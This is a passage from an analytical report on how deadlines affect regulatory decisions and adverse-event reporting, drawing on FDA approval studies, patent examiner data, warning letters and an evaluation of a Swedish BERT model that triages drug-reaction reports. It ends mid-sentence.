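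The FDA objected at once, saying it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the agency's drug center, added that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In a published reply, Carpenter acknowledged mistakes the FDA had found but said the agency's own records also contained errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reported that, in the revised data, the 88 drugs approved near the deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem, and that Carpenter stood by his conclusions. But 15% of 88 is only about 13 drugs, so correcting a few approval dates could change the result noticeably.

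*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with more data. It first showed that the deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. For each month of review, the researchers estimated the chance that a drug still under review would be approved that month. Under the six-month deadline, this chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before 1992, there was no peak in the sixth month. For standard drugs, the peak was in the twelfth month under the 12-month deadline and moved to the tenth month when the deadline was cut to 10 months. This pattern is hard to explain by anything other than the deadlines.

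They then compared later safety problems among 337 drugs. The table gives the results for drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, relative to the others. The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Later event | Ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning (odds) | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons (odds) | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
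| Safety alerts (number per drug) | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A dosage form taken off the market (odds) | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size is very uncertain because the intervals are wide. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. They also matched drugs approved near the deadline with similar drugs approved at other times.

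These adjustments may not capture how difficult each drug was to assess. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, a study of 222 products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, found 1.9 times as many safety events among those approved near the deadline. But products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) found that drugs with reviews of more than 400 days reached their first safety action in about a sixth of the time. The likely reason is that reviewers finish quickly when the evidence is clear and take longer when it is troubling, not that a long review makes a drug dangerous.

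The comparison group in the deadline studies includes easy drugs approved early, which make the near-deadline group look worse, and troubling drugs approved long after the deadline, which make the near-deadline group look better. To get around this, Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the deadlines existed, and the results were similar. This is a better comparison, although medicine and safety monitoring had also changed between the two periods.

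The dispute over the data may have a similar source. Throckmorton's "vast majority" is hard to reconcile with a count of 88 drugs in 13 years, because the 2012 sample contains 337 drugs from a slightly longer period. One possible explanation is that the FDA sets a new deadline when a company resubmits a drug after a refusal, whereas the 2012 paper counts months from the first submission. If so, some drugs in the comparison group were also approved just before a deadline, which would tend to hide a real effect.

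Researchers from the FDA remained skeptical. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that priority drugs and drugs approved with a boxed warning were more likely to have serious problems later. Most other easily counted facts about a review did not predict such problems. They concluded that reviewers might not have been able to avoid these problems with the data they had. If that is right, an extra month would have changed little. The 2001–2010 study is evidence against this, but it covers many of the same drugs as Carpenter's papers, so it is only partly independent support for their findings.

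More time could improve how the FDA handles a danger it already knows about, even if it would not reveal a hidden one. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage occurs in the last steps of a review, when the agency consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a rush to finalize labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs, though the evidence that this difference was largest near the deadline is weak. Medical review of a safety case also comes late in the process, so any days lost earlier leave less time for the human check.

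### The year-end rush

Officials also hurry when no rule requires it. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) examined about 8,000 drug approvals in the United States, Europe and East Asia. If regulators spread approvals evenly, about 8% would fall in December, but 15% did in the United States and 21% did elsewhere. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in China, Japan and South Korea.

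The formal deadlines can't explain this, because they run from the date of each application and differ between countries. An annual quota at the FDA can't explain it either, because the agency's reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that officials like to finish pending work before a break, and that they do so by approving drugs because the public notices approvals and rarely gives credit for refusals.

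Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. This comparison probably understates the difference in one respect, since a drug approved in December has had less time on the market to accumulate reports than one approved in January. The difference was larger in years when regulators left more of their approvals until December.

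Cohen and colleagues checked whether regulators save risky drugs for the end of the year, and whether companies time their applications to get a lenient December review. They found that December drugs were no more novel than others, either chemically or in what they targeted in the body. They also calculated when each US drug would have been approved if the FDA had taken exactly the standard time. Drugs due in December by this calculation had no more adverse effects than others. The excess appeared only among drugs actually approved in December, so the timing of applications is an unlikely cause.

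This test does not rule out differences that emerge during a review. Officials might settle their most doubtful files at the end of the year even if those files arrived at random. Reports are also a crude measure of harm. Popular drugs receive more of them, which Cohen and colleagues addressed by adjusting for US sales and use, but a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the event. Their estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year is therefore speculative. The low figure multiplies 77 December drugs a year by 1,200 reports each, takes 20% of the total as excess, and assumes that the drugs caused every death in the excess reports.

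For safety reporting, the more useful finding is that people create their own deadlines. A company that measures its backlog at the end of each month may see the same rush then, even if every case still has a week left before its legal deadline.

### Patent examiners with less time per application

The US Patent and Trademark Office provides a better test because it gives the same examiner less time per application at each higher pay grade. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed examiners through their careers using 1.4 million applications. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours per application at grade 7 and 23.4 at grade 14. For simple tools, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

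As examiners' time fell by half, they searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to write because the examiner must piece together several earlier sources. According to a later version of Frakes and Wasserman's paper, the share of applications that examiners granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. The paper's percentages imply a starting grant rate of about two thirds, so the share refused fell from about 33% to between 14% and 23%, a drop of roughly a third to more than half.

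This comparison avoids many of the problems with the drug studies. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within each technical group, so senior examiners don't get easier ones. Frakes and Wasserman compare each examiner with their own earlier record, so differences in leniency between examiners can't explain the result. Examiners also reach a given grade after different numbers of years, so the researchers can separate the effect of a promotion from that of experience. In one analysis, experience alone made examiners stricter, but the share of applications they granted jumped at each relevant promotion.

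Promotion can also change how closely examiners are supervised. Above a certain point in grade 13, they no longer need a colleague's approval for some decisions, which might make them more lenient. Promotions at lower grades reduce examiners' time without changing this supervision, so Frakes and Wasserman can examine the effect of time separately. Another concern is that the office promotes people partly for meeting their workload targets. An examiner who had just learned to work faster by granting more patents might be promoted for it, although this would not obviously produce a sudden jump in grants after the promotion.

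More grants are a problem only if the extra patents are bad. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman checked whether the same inventors also obtained patents in Europe and Japan, where the legal standards are similar but the offices spend more on each application. The inventors succeeded less often there when the American examiner had been promoted to a grade that allows less time per application. Foreign offices can be wrong too, but comparing their decisions is a more direct check on the quality of decisions than counting adverse effects.

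Time pressure pushed examiners here toward granting applications because the law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who cannot explain why it should fail must grant it. A safety database can create the same imbalance. If a reviewer can accept the software's "non-serious" label with one click but must write a justification to change it, disagreeing takes longer than agreeing.

### The four-hour target in English emergency departments

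In England, the National Health Service required emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all patients within four hours of arrival. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), by Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, estimates that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%, even though doctors could have responded to the deadline by examining patients carelessly.

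The target applied across England, so there was no comparable group of English hospitals without it. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye instead used the spike in departures just before the four-hour limit. They estimated how many patients would have left at each time without the target by fitting a smooth curve to the waiting times far from the limit. They then compared the outcomes this curve implied with the actual outcomes of patients whose waits were close to the limit.

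To meet the target, doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to the hospital, which raised costs. The lower mortality might have come from the extra admissions rather than the shorter waits. To separate the two, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye compared patients by severity of illness and hospitals by crowding. The pattern of deaths suggested that the shorter waits were responsible.

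The estimate depends on the smooth curve, so if sicker patients would have been concentrated around four hours even without a target, the estimated effect of the deadline could reflect that ordinary pattern instead. The extra admissions are also hard to rule out completely as part of the explanation, since doctors had reason to worry about the people they admitted. But death is a much clearer outcome than an adverse-event report, and a hospital cannot lower its mortality by misrecording departure times.

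### Waiting time and working time

The patent and hospital results conflict less than they seem to, because the limits applied to different things. The Patent Office can take several years to decide an application, but the examiner spends only 19 hours on it on average. The office's allowances reduced those hours but not the years of waiting. The four-hour target covered the patient's whole stay, much of which was waiting, so hospitals could meet it partly by shortening the waits.

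The FDA's average drug review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News, and fees from drug companies paid for more reviewers. Presumably, some of the time saved was time when nobody was working on the application. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall, since patients got useful drugs sooner. Their evidence of harm concerns applications that were still unfinished near the deadline, when there was no idle time left to remove.

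A reporting deadline also covers the whole time a case is held, including the wait before review. On an ordinary day, it therefore mainly keeps cases from being forgotten. It reduces the time for human review only when a backlog has left no time to spare.

Whether that happens depends on the length of the deadline and the size of the surge. The surge in the queueing example created a backlog of about 13 working days, which is too long for a 15-day deadline. A 30-day deadline allows about 21 working days, so the same reviewer could give every case its full 10 minutes and still send every report on time. But the patients' cases would wait longer, and a surge that lasted twice as long would use up the extra time.

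A drug's chance of approval fell sharply after the FDA's deadline passed, probably because a late drug no longer counted toward the 90% goal. A company that measures only the share of reports it sends on time gives its staff the same reason to neglect an overdue case, even though the case is still legally due immediately.

### Reporting and deciding

The FDA cannot provisionally approve a drug at the deadline and finish its review afterward. It can change the label or withdraw the drug later, but patients will already have taken it. In the 2001–2010 study, the first new safety event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. A granted patent is also hard to undo, and its owner can demand license fees until someone successfully challenges it.

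A company with a duty to report can report what it knows and amend the report later, as with the biopsy result in the liver case. An early report may contain a mistake, but the regulator knows the case exists and can ask questions. Time pressure should therefore harm reporting less than it harms drug approval, as long as staff who run out of time send the report.

In each natural experiment, people under pressure tended to choose the outcome that was easiest to justify or carry out. Drug regulators approved drugs, patent examiners granted patents, and emergency doctors admitted patients. Admission was the cautious choice, because the patient stayed under medical care and another doctor could reconsider the diagnosis, whereas approving a drug or granting a patent ended the review. Sending a safety report now and correcting it later resembles admission.

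But the company must first decide whether it has something to report, and AI triage operates at this point. If a hurried reviewer wrongly accepts the AI's label of "invalid" or "non-serious", there is no timely first report to amend. Accepting such a label is a decision, just as the patent examiner's is, even though the law calls the overall duty reporting.

The FDA's reviewers could also meet a deadline by rejecting an application. Carpenter and colleagues note that a rejection before the deadline often just returns the work to the company, with little risk to the agency's reputation. The company then has a strong incentive to submit more data. A patient's wife who has called once about her husband's liver has no such incentive, and she will probably never learn that someone closed the case.

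Sending every doubtful case early would avoid this problem, but it would postpone some of the work to the follow-ups. That helps during a two-week surge, when the reviewer will have more time afterward, but not when more cases arrive every month than the team can handle.

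## Late reports and what inspectors found

Regulators know when they received each safety report, and the company must state when it learned of the event, so anyone with both dates can work out whether the report was late. Checking whether a reviewer judged the case properly takes more effort, because somebody has to reopen the file. Researchers have therefore measured lateness in millions of reports, while most of the evidence on wrong decisions comes from a small number of inspections.

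### Late device reports in the United States

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) measured the delay in manufacturers' initial reports to MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problems, from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to file these reports. The counts in the table come from BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the publisher's summary of the study.

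| Time from the company's notice to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |
| Total | 4,432,548 | 100% |

About 600,000 reports, or 13.5% of the total, were certainly late. If every report without usable dates was also late, the share would be 29%. BMJ Group's headline figure of "over 1.2 million" late reports is based on that assumption, so it is an upper limit. Some of the unusable dates were clearly errors, because they implied the company had reported the event before hearing of it.

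The true figure could also be higher than the dates suggest. Manufacturers supply the date on which they learned of an event, so a company that enters a later date will appear to have reported on time. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, notes that the database does not mark which reports fell under the five-day rule for urgent dangers, so a report that took 20 days counts as on time even if the law allowed only five. The database also lacks events that companies never reported.

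Companies sent death reports late less often (1,004 of 13,587, or 7.4%) than injury reports (12.8%) or malfunction reports (14.0%). They may have put deaths first. However, MedTech Dive reports that the database often lists deaths as injuries or malfunctions, so the comparison is rough. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% were late for class III devices, the highest risk class, compared with 6.9% for class I, the lowest.

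### A few companies and very long delays

Three of the 3,028 manufacturers sent 54.8% of the late reports, according to Schneider (2025) in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*. Becton Dickinson (BD) sent 25.2%, Medtronic 19.5% and Dentsply 10.1%. Thirteen of the more than 88,000 devices accounted for over half of the late reports.

Two thirds of the late device reports arrived more than six months after the company learned of the event, and many came in large batches. A general shortage of reviewers would probably make many companies late, but mostly by days or weeks. In the queueing example, 30 days of overload created a backlog of only 13 working days. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of all late reports, or about 42,000. Its maker had been sending other reports on time throughout, then sent all the late ones in the month it recalled the device.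 This looks more like a company submitting old records it had accumulated than one working slowly through a queue.

Large companies send more reports of every kind, so they can be expected to send more late ones. But the top three sent more than half of the late reports. If they had been late only as often as everyone else, they would have had to send more than half of all reports. The other 3,025 manufacturers also sent about 271,000 late reports, at least 8% of their reports with valid dates. An ordinary shortage of staff could explain some of those. It could also explain long delays within a single company, if the staff there kept setting aside old cases to deal with new ones.

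A BD spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the company's late reports came from a review of two million service records, not from customer complaints that had waited in a queue. The review followed an inspection in March 2020 and covered records going back to 2018. If that is right, about 150,000 of the late reports concern events that nobody had recognized as reportable, and the staff who first handled those records made the same kind of mistake as software that marks a valid case "invalid". The mistake showed up as late reports only because the company went back over the records.

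Everhart and colleagues could not determine why companies reported late. They suggest that some may have knowingly withheld information and others may have taken time to verify events, but two dates are not enough to tell which happened. The data also don't cover staffing, caseloads or software. Withholding is plausible. MedTech Dive cites an investigation by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica, which found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports about its breathing machines before it notified the FDA. Philips recalled more than 15 million of the machines in 2021.

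*Postmarketing Drug Safety Compliance*, a set of FDA slides (Kothary, 2020), describes guidance for companies that lost staff or received many more reports during the pandemic. These companies could store certain reports and send them within six months of returning to normal. The slides are about drugs, but the guidance covers medical products in general, so the FDA may have tolerated some of the delays in the device data.

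### Late drug reports

The closest equivalent for drugs is *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015). It examined reports that the FDA received from January 2004 to June 2014, according to the managed care journal AJMC. Companies sent slightly under 10% of these reports after the 15-day deadline. Reports involving a death were more likely to be late, the opposite of the pattern for devices.

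Ma and colleagues thought companies might be spending longer verifying deaths, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*. If so, some reviewers took extra care over the gravest cases and accepted that the reports would be late, instead of rushing to meet the deadline. Ma and colleagues also believed that 10% was an underestimate, because FDA warning letters had accused some companies of classifying serious events as less serious than they were. A case that a company wrongly marks "non-serious" falls outside the 15-day category, so it cannot count as late there.

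The detailed American inspection statistics are old. In Kothary's figures for fiscal years 2017 to 2019, late or unreported expedited cases made up 19% to 27% of the FDA's observations (problems that inspectors record). Adding late or missing routine cases and periodic reports brings the total to about half. Inadequate written procedures accounted for another 19% to 30% and incomplete submissions for 6% to 14%, and no category covers poor medical review.

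These categories make lateness look more distinct than it is. "Late or unreported" combines slow review with errors of judgment, because it covers both cases that a reviewer reached too late and cases that someone wrongly threw out. Inspectors also check content to some extent. Gelber's *Inspection Readiness*, another FDA presentation, lists "incomplete, or inaccurate" 15-day reports among the things they look for.

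Inspectors in other countries have found a different mix of problems. TGA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Program Metrics Report January 2021* (2022), from Australia's medicines regulator, lists 55 deficiencies for 2021. Only six concerned the reporting of adverse reactions, and none of those was critical, the most severe grade. Two of the three critical deficiencies concerned how companies collected reports. In Britain, figures from the medicines regulator for April 2014 to March 2015 show that 4% of critical findings concerned the management of individual cases, while 26% concerned signal management, the search for patterns across many cases (MHRA, 2015). The following year, the MHRA placed 18% of major findings, the next grade down, under case management, a category that includes more than lateness.

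The American, British and Australian regulators group their findings differently and choose which companies to inspect partly by risk, so their figures don't show that American companies report later than British or Australian ones. But the British and Australian figures do show that inspectors can find problems other than late reports when they examine the whole safety system.

### Seven weeks in medical review at Novo Nordisk

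The FDA's warning letter to Novo Nordisk, dated March 5, 2026, describes a human review step that failed under a 15-day reporting deadline. FDA investigators visited the company's US arm from January 13 to February 7, 2025. In one case they found, a consumer had reported suicidal thoughts while taking semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| December 9, 2024 | 0 | The company receives the report |
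| December 16 | 7 | The case enters medical review |
| December 19 | 10 | Medical review should be complete under the company's procedure |
| December 24 | 15 | The report is legally due |
| January 13, 2025 | 35 | The FDA's inspection begins |
| February 3 | 56 | A reviewer performs the medical review, after the inspection identified the case |
| February 5 | 58 | The company sends the report |

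The case entered medical review two days before the company's own limit and then waited 49 days. Once someone opened it, the company reviewed and sent it in two days. The procedure left enough time for the work, and reviewing the case faster would have made almost no difference to the delay, because nearly all of it passed before anyone opened the case.

The letter does not establish why the case waited seven weeks. The FDA faults Novo Nordisk for giving no adequate root cause and not assessing how many other cases were affected. If reviewers were taking cases in order of arrival, the wait would mean a seven-week backlog and many other late reports, but the case could also have been overlooked without any backlog. The wait included the Christmas holidays, but they cannot account for most of it. The letter also does not mention AI, so it is not evidence that sorting software caused the delay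 or would have prevented it.

The wrongly rejected cases are more revealing because the letter gives reasons for them. The company's written procedure allowed staff to reject an event if the person reporting it believed the drug was not responsible. A consumer taking liraglutide, another of the company's drugs, had a disabling stroke and said it was unrelated to the drug, and the company rejected the case. As in the invented liver case, US law required a report whatever the person reporting the event believed. Whoever rejected the stroke case could have made this error by following the procedure correctly, without being tired or hurried.

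Novo Nordisk had noticed this problem itself and opened an internal investigation in April 2024. It closed the investigation in December without confirming that it had sent all the missing cases to the FDA. The faulty definition was still in the current procedure when the inspectors arrived.

Other cases failed the validity check because nobody had entered a patient identifier. One was a report that a man taking semaglutide had died. The inspectors found the identifier in the source documents, such as the original records of what callers had said. The company had linked this type of error to a call-center contractor and replaced the contractor in October 2023, but staff continued to reject valid cases for the same reason. A reviewer who saw only the database entry could not have noticed the mistake, even with more time.

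The company also told staff not to contact members of the public for more information without their consent, which US rules do not require. It closed one report of a death under this policy without sending it to the FDA. In another case, a physician told a company representative that a patient on semaglutide had died by suicide, and the company recorded no attempt to find out more. It had still not submitted that case when the FDA issued the letter, more than a year after the inspection.

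The FDA charged the rejected stroke and death cases as failures to report within 15 days. Inspection statistics don't distinguish such errors from delays like the case that waited seven weeks. But the company proposed different remedies for the two problems. For the delays, it promised a daily review of cases at each stage of processing. For the rejections, it planned to check entries against source documents, replace call-center agents with health professionals, and re-examine old cases. The daily review would catch a stalled case but not one that someone had wrongly closed on the day it came in.

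### Complaints that device makers left open

Device companies can also report an event and then fail to investigate it. FDA's *Envoy Medical Inc* (2025), a warning letter to the maker of an implanted hearing system, describes three complaints:

| Complaint | Received | Reported to the FDA | State in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden battery failure | September 28, 2023 | After 197 days | Awaiting engineering review |
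| Faulty sensor, replaced by surgery | August 22, 2024 | After 176 days | Awaiting tests |
| Implant removed because of infection | November 25, 2024 | After 23 days | Investigation unfinished |

In the battery case, the company met in September and October 2024 without deciding which engineer should investigate, and it put the decision off until November. In its reply to the FDA, it acknowledged that it had diverted resources to other work. This is the closest either letter comes to showing a staff shortage, although the company had evidently chosen to use its staff elsewhere.

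The infection report met the 30-day deadline, but the FDA still objected because the investigation was unfinished seven months later. The FDA cited the two reports that took about six months as examples of poor complaint handling, not as a separate reporting violation. At least in this letter, the FDA treated work the company had not done as seriously as a missed deadline.

Such complaint problems are fairly common in warning letters but seldom the main reason for one. The law firm Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2025) covers 17 device letters, nearly all from the third quarter of 2025, eight of which cite violations of complaint-file rules. In its *US FDA CDRH warning letters review 2025*, the consultancy Emergo by UL judged that complaints, reporting or recalls were the main issue in two letters in 2023, one in 2024 and four in 2025. Neither count separates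 backlogs from other failings, such as missing records.

### More incident reports in Europe

European device makers argue that they report too much. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, points out in *MDR/IVDR simplification proposal provides a more proportionate approach to life cycle oversight* (2026) that reports of serious incidents rose by over 20% while corrective actions rose by only 1%. The association takes this as a sign that much of the extra reporting is redundant and has not made devices safer. It supports the European Commission's plan to relax several rules for device makers.

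The figures cover 2022 to 2024 and come from the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745* (2025), a review of the device rules. The Commission sees the increase as evidence of a greater capacity to detect risks, but says it cannot tell whether devices have changed or companies are only reporting more events. Most devices in use still date from the earlier rules, which makes the comparison harder.

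The number of recalls would not rise with the number of reports even if every report were useful. Suppose a fault in one model of infusion pump leads to 50 incident reports and one recall. If hospitals become better at reporting and send 60, there is still only one recall, but the maker may discover the fault sooner. The extra ten reports could also show that a suspected fault is rare enough to leave alone. To test whether the reports were redundant, researchers would have to find out how many contained information new to the company or regulator, or whether corrective actions came earlier.

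The same evaluation contains better support for the industry's complaint. A quarter of respondents to the Commission's consultation, mainly manufacturers, said that some of the incident reports they had sent did not meet the criteria. Some of this over-reporting is deliberate, because EU law requires manufacturers to report when they are unsure. The extra reports add work for the people who handle them. The illustrative reviewer can finish 42 cases a day and normally receives 38. With 20% more, she would receive about 46, and her backlog would grow every day.

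But most companies may not have had such an increase. Only 26 of 170 respondents (15%) said they were sending more incident reports than under the old rules. The Commission suggests that a small number of manufacturers may account for much of the growth, or that companies and authorities count reports differently. The first explanation would be similar to the American data, where a few companies sent most of the late reports. If it is correct, an average increase of 20% could mean severe overload for a few review teams and no change for the rest.

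### Why lateness may get more attention than a careless check

Every month, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) sends each company files showing which of its drug reports were late. EMA's *Compliance notifications explanation and Q&A* (2025) says the files list every late case by number and graph the share of cases sent on time. They also give the exact day of submission, counted from day 0, as Paternoster-Howe explains in an agency presentation. Neither source describes a similar monthly list of cases that a reviewer approved too quickly, and it is hard to see how the agency could compile one from the reports alone.

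A manager therefore has reason to shorten reviews to keep reports on time. In the 30-day surge described earlier, full-length reviews would make about 1,000 reports late if every case were due in 15 days. Shorter reviews would avoid nearly all of those late reports but let through about nine more errors. If the regulator sees every late report but inspectors would find only one wrong approval in 20, the manager can expect the regulator to notice the 1,000 late reports but probably none of the nine additional errors. Even a manager who considered one missed liver injury far worse than a hundred late reports might find it hard to defend full-length reviews to a superior.

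Wrong rejections can improve a company's on-time score. If a company sends 95 of 100 cases on time, its score is 95%. If staff wrongly mark the five late cases "invalid" before sending them, the score becomes 100%, because those cases no longer count. Nothing in the Novo Nordisk letter suggests that anyone did this on purpose. But a company that judges its reviewers or software by the share of reports sent on time will not notice when it happens by accident.

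This argument is weaker because regulators have rarely punished lateness either. Rita Redberg, who edited the journal that published the 2015 drug study and later worked on the device study with Everhart, said at the time that the companies had faced no disciplinary action for late reports. In Kothary's figures for fiscal year 2019, none of the FDA's drug-safety inspections ended in the category that can lead to a warning letter. For devices, ECA's *FDA Warning Letter Statistics on Medical Devices in the Past Fiscal Year* counts 44 warning letters of all kinds in fiscal year 2025, few compared with the hundreds of thousands of late reports in Everhart and colleagues' data. According to the FDA's page on its *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting Compliance Program*, companies may face enforcement if they don't promptly and adequately correct what inspectors find, which leaves them room to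 avoid it.

If reviewers sacrifice care for punctuality, the pressure probably comes less from fines than from monthly percentages, internal targets and the fear of an inspection. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly these affect the time reviewers spend on a case. A company could find out by having a second person reread the source documents for approved and rejected cases, then comparing the share of decisions that change each month with the share of reports filed on time. If a larger share of decisions changes in the months when it is hardest to report on time, the effort to meet deadlines is making reviews less accurate.

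## AI triage in use at regulators and companies

Records of late reports do not show which companies were using AI to sort their cases. The best public list of AI systems in routine use for drug safety comes from CIOMS. Its experts found in 2025 that much of the work in this field was still experimental. The table groups the systems on that list and adds the likely result of a mistake. VigiBase is the World Health Organization's global database of reports, EudraVigilance is the EU's, and Lareb is the Dutch national center for drug safety.

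| Task | Where it is in use | Likely result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting individual case reports | Swedish Medical Products Agency, drug companies | A serious case waits |
| Finding duplicate reports | The FDA's drug database, VigiBase | Two patients become one case |
| Coding the names of medicines | VigiBase | The case counts against the wrong drug |
| Searching the scientific literature | EudraVigilance, Lareb | A published case never enters the database |
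| Finding patterns across many reports | VigiBase, Lareb, other authorities and companies | Assessors notice a real danger later |

Only the first row describes AI triage of cases, and little evidence about it has been published. The Swedish agency has published one detailed paper. For companies, CIOMS cites a 2023 conference abstract about finding suspected medication errors in free text, which is a different task from judging whether a case is valid or serious. CIOMS adds that companies may mostly use software vendors' products, and that these have not been publicly described.

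The list gives only examples, so other systems may be in use. French health authorities, for instance, use models that find adverse reactions in free-text reports and classify their seriousness, according to the paper on the Swedish model, *BERT based natural language processing for triage of adverse drug reaction reports* (Bergman, Dürlich and colleagues, 2023).

### The Swedish model

Doctors and patients in Sweden can report reactions to medicines directly to the Medical Products Agency, the national regulator. They mark on the form whether the reaction was serious, and the agency's assessors take serious reports first. If a patient describes a hospital stay but doesn't mark the reaction as serious, the report waits with the non-serious ones. An AI model estimates whether a report is serious using only the description and the listed reactions, so the agency can move up unmarked reports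 that the model rates as serious.

Bergman and colleagues started with a BERT model already trained on general Swedish. BERT is an older type of language model, much smaller than those behind today's chatbots. They trained it further on about 90,000 old reports, which helped only slightly. They then trained it to classify seriousness using 14,985 reports from 2017 to 2020, holding back a fifth of these to check its performance. When tested on 3,443 reports from the first half of 2021, the finished model correctly classified 65.8% of the serious reports (its recall) and 91.3% of the non-serious ones (its specificity).

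They also gave 200 reports to two experienced assessors, who saw the same text as the model. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Serious reports missed, of 93 | False alarms, of 107 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 32 | 11 | 0.739 |
| Assessor 1 | 21 | 23 | 0.766 |
| Assessor 2 | 24 | 16 | 0.775 |

The model that Bergman and colleagues describe as close to human level missed serious reports about a third more often than one assessor and half more often than the other. Its F1 score was close to human level because it raised fewer false alarms, but these matter less than missed cases when a missed case can pass its deadline.

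Some of the misses are probably not real errors, because the agency never downgrades a report that the sender marked serious, even when nothing in the text supports the label. In several of the 200 reports, the models and the assessors agreed with each other but not with the database. Both the model and the assessors may therefore be more accurate than these figures show.

The paper does not give the most important figure for the agency's purpose, which is how many serious reports the model finds among those that senders wrongly marked non-serious. The test mixed these with reports that senders had marked correctly. The two groups could easily differ, since a sender who doesn't recognize a reaction as serious may also describe it in less alarming words.

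Bergman and colleagues also did not test the model on a surge of reports. Reports about COVID-19 vaccines increased rapidly from early 2021, and assessors prioritized those marked serious, which skewed the data. The 2021 test therefore left out vaccine reports. This avoided the skew, but it also excluded the reports that were putting assessors under the most pressure.

As a national authority, the agency has its own deadlines under Article 107a of Directive 2001/83/EC: 15 days to send serious reports to EudraVigilance and 90 days for non-serious ones. But the paper doesn't measure lateness or the assessors' time per report, and it doesn't give figures for how often they disagreed with the model in daily work. It describes a test and recommends putting such models into use, so its figures predate any routine use.

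The model's mistakes do limited damage when it is used as the paper proposes, because assessors still process every report and the model only moves some of them forward. If it misses a serious report that the sender marked non-serious, that report waits only slightly longer than it would have without the model, because other reports moved ahead of it. A company that lets software assign the first label doesn't have this protection.

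### What a human check would recover

Suppose a company sorted cases using only a model as accurate as the Swedish one, and received the same mix of cases as in the 2021 test. For every 1,000 serious cases, it would receive 1,943 non-serious ones. The model would put 658 serious cases and 169 non-serious cases on the fast track. The slow track would hold the other 2,116 cases, of which 342, or about one in six, would be serious.

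Suppose a reviewer now rereads the slow pile and recognizes 77.4% of serious reports, as the first Swedish assessor did. If her mistakes were unrelated to the model's, she would find 265 of the 342 serious cases it missed. But some cases may be hard for both. In the worst case, the 226 of the 1,000 serious cases that she would miss on her own are all among those 342, and she would find only 116.

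| Check of the slow pile | Serious cases recovered | Still on the slow track |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 342 |
| Every case, mistakes unrelated to the model's | 265 | 77 |
| Every case, mistakes overlap completely | 116 | 226 |
| Every case, but hurrying cuts her recall to 50% | 171 | 171 |
| One case in ten, mistakes unrelated to the model's | 26 | 316 |

The real overlap is probably between the extremes, since a vague description is hard for anyone to classify. The hurried row is based on an invented recall figure and the assumption that the mistakes are unrelated.

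The slow pile contains 72% of all cases, so a company that rereads all of it saves little reading, although it still benefits from seeing the flagged cases first. If it rereads a tenth of the pile, it learns roughly how often the software is wrong but corrects few of the mistakes.

The company could instead lower the score at which the model flags a case. This would catch more of the serious cases but also raise more false alarms. However, Bergman and colleagues found that their BERT models tended to give extreme scores even when they were wrong, so a lower threshold would recover fewer missed cases than expected. For the same reason, sending only the uncertain cases to a person would leave many of the model's mistakes unreviewed.

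With the Swedish figures, the backlog of 540 cases in the earlier surge example would hold nearly 90 serious ones instead of about five.

### Company models

Ball and Dal Pan report only F1 scores for the three company systems they summarize. The seriousness classifier scored 0.76 to 0.79, a case-processing system scored between 0.36 and 0.91 depending on the task, and a system for judging causality scored 0.71 when compared with safety staff at the drug company Roche.

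F1 alone leaves a wide range of possible recall. If precision is perfect, recall is at its lowest:

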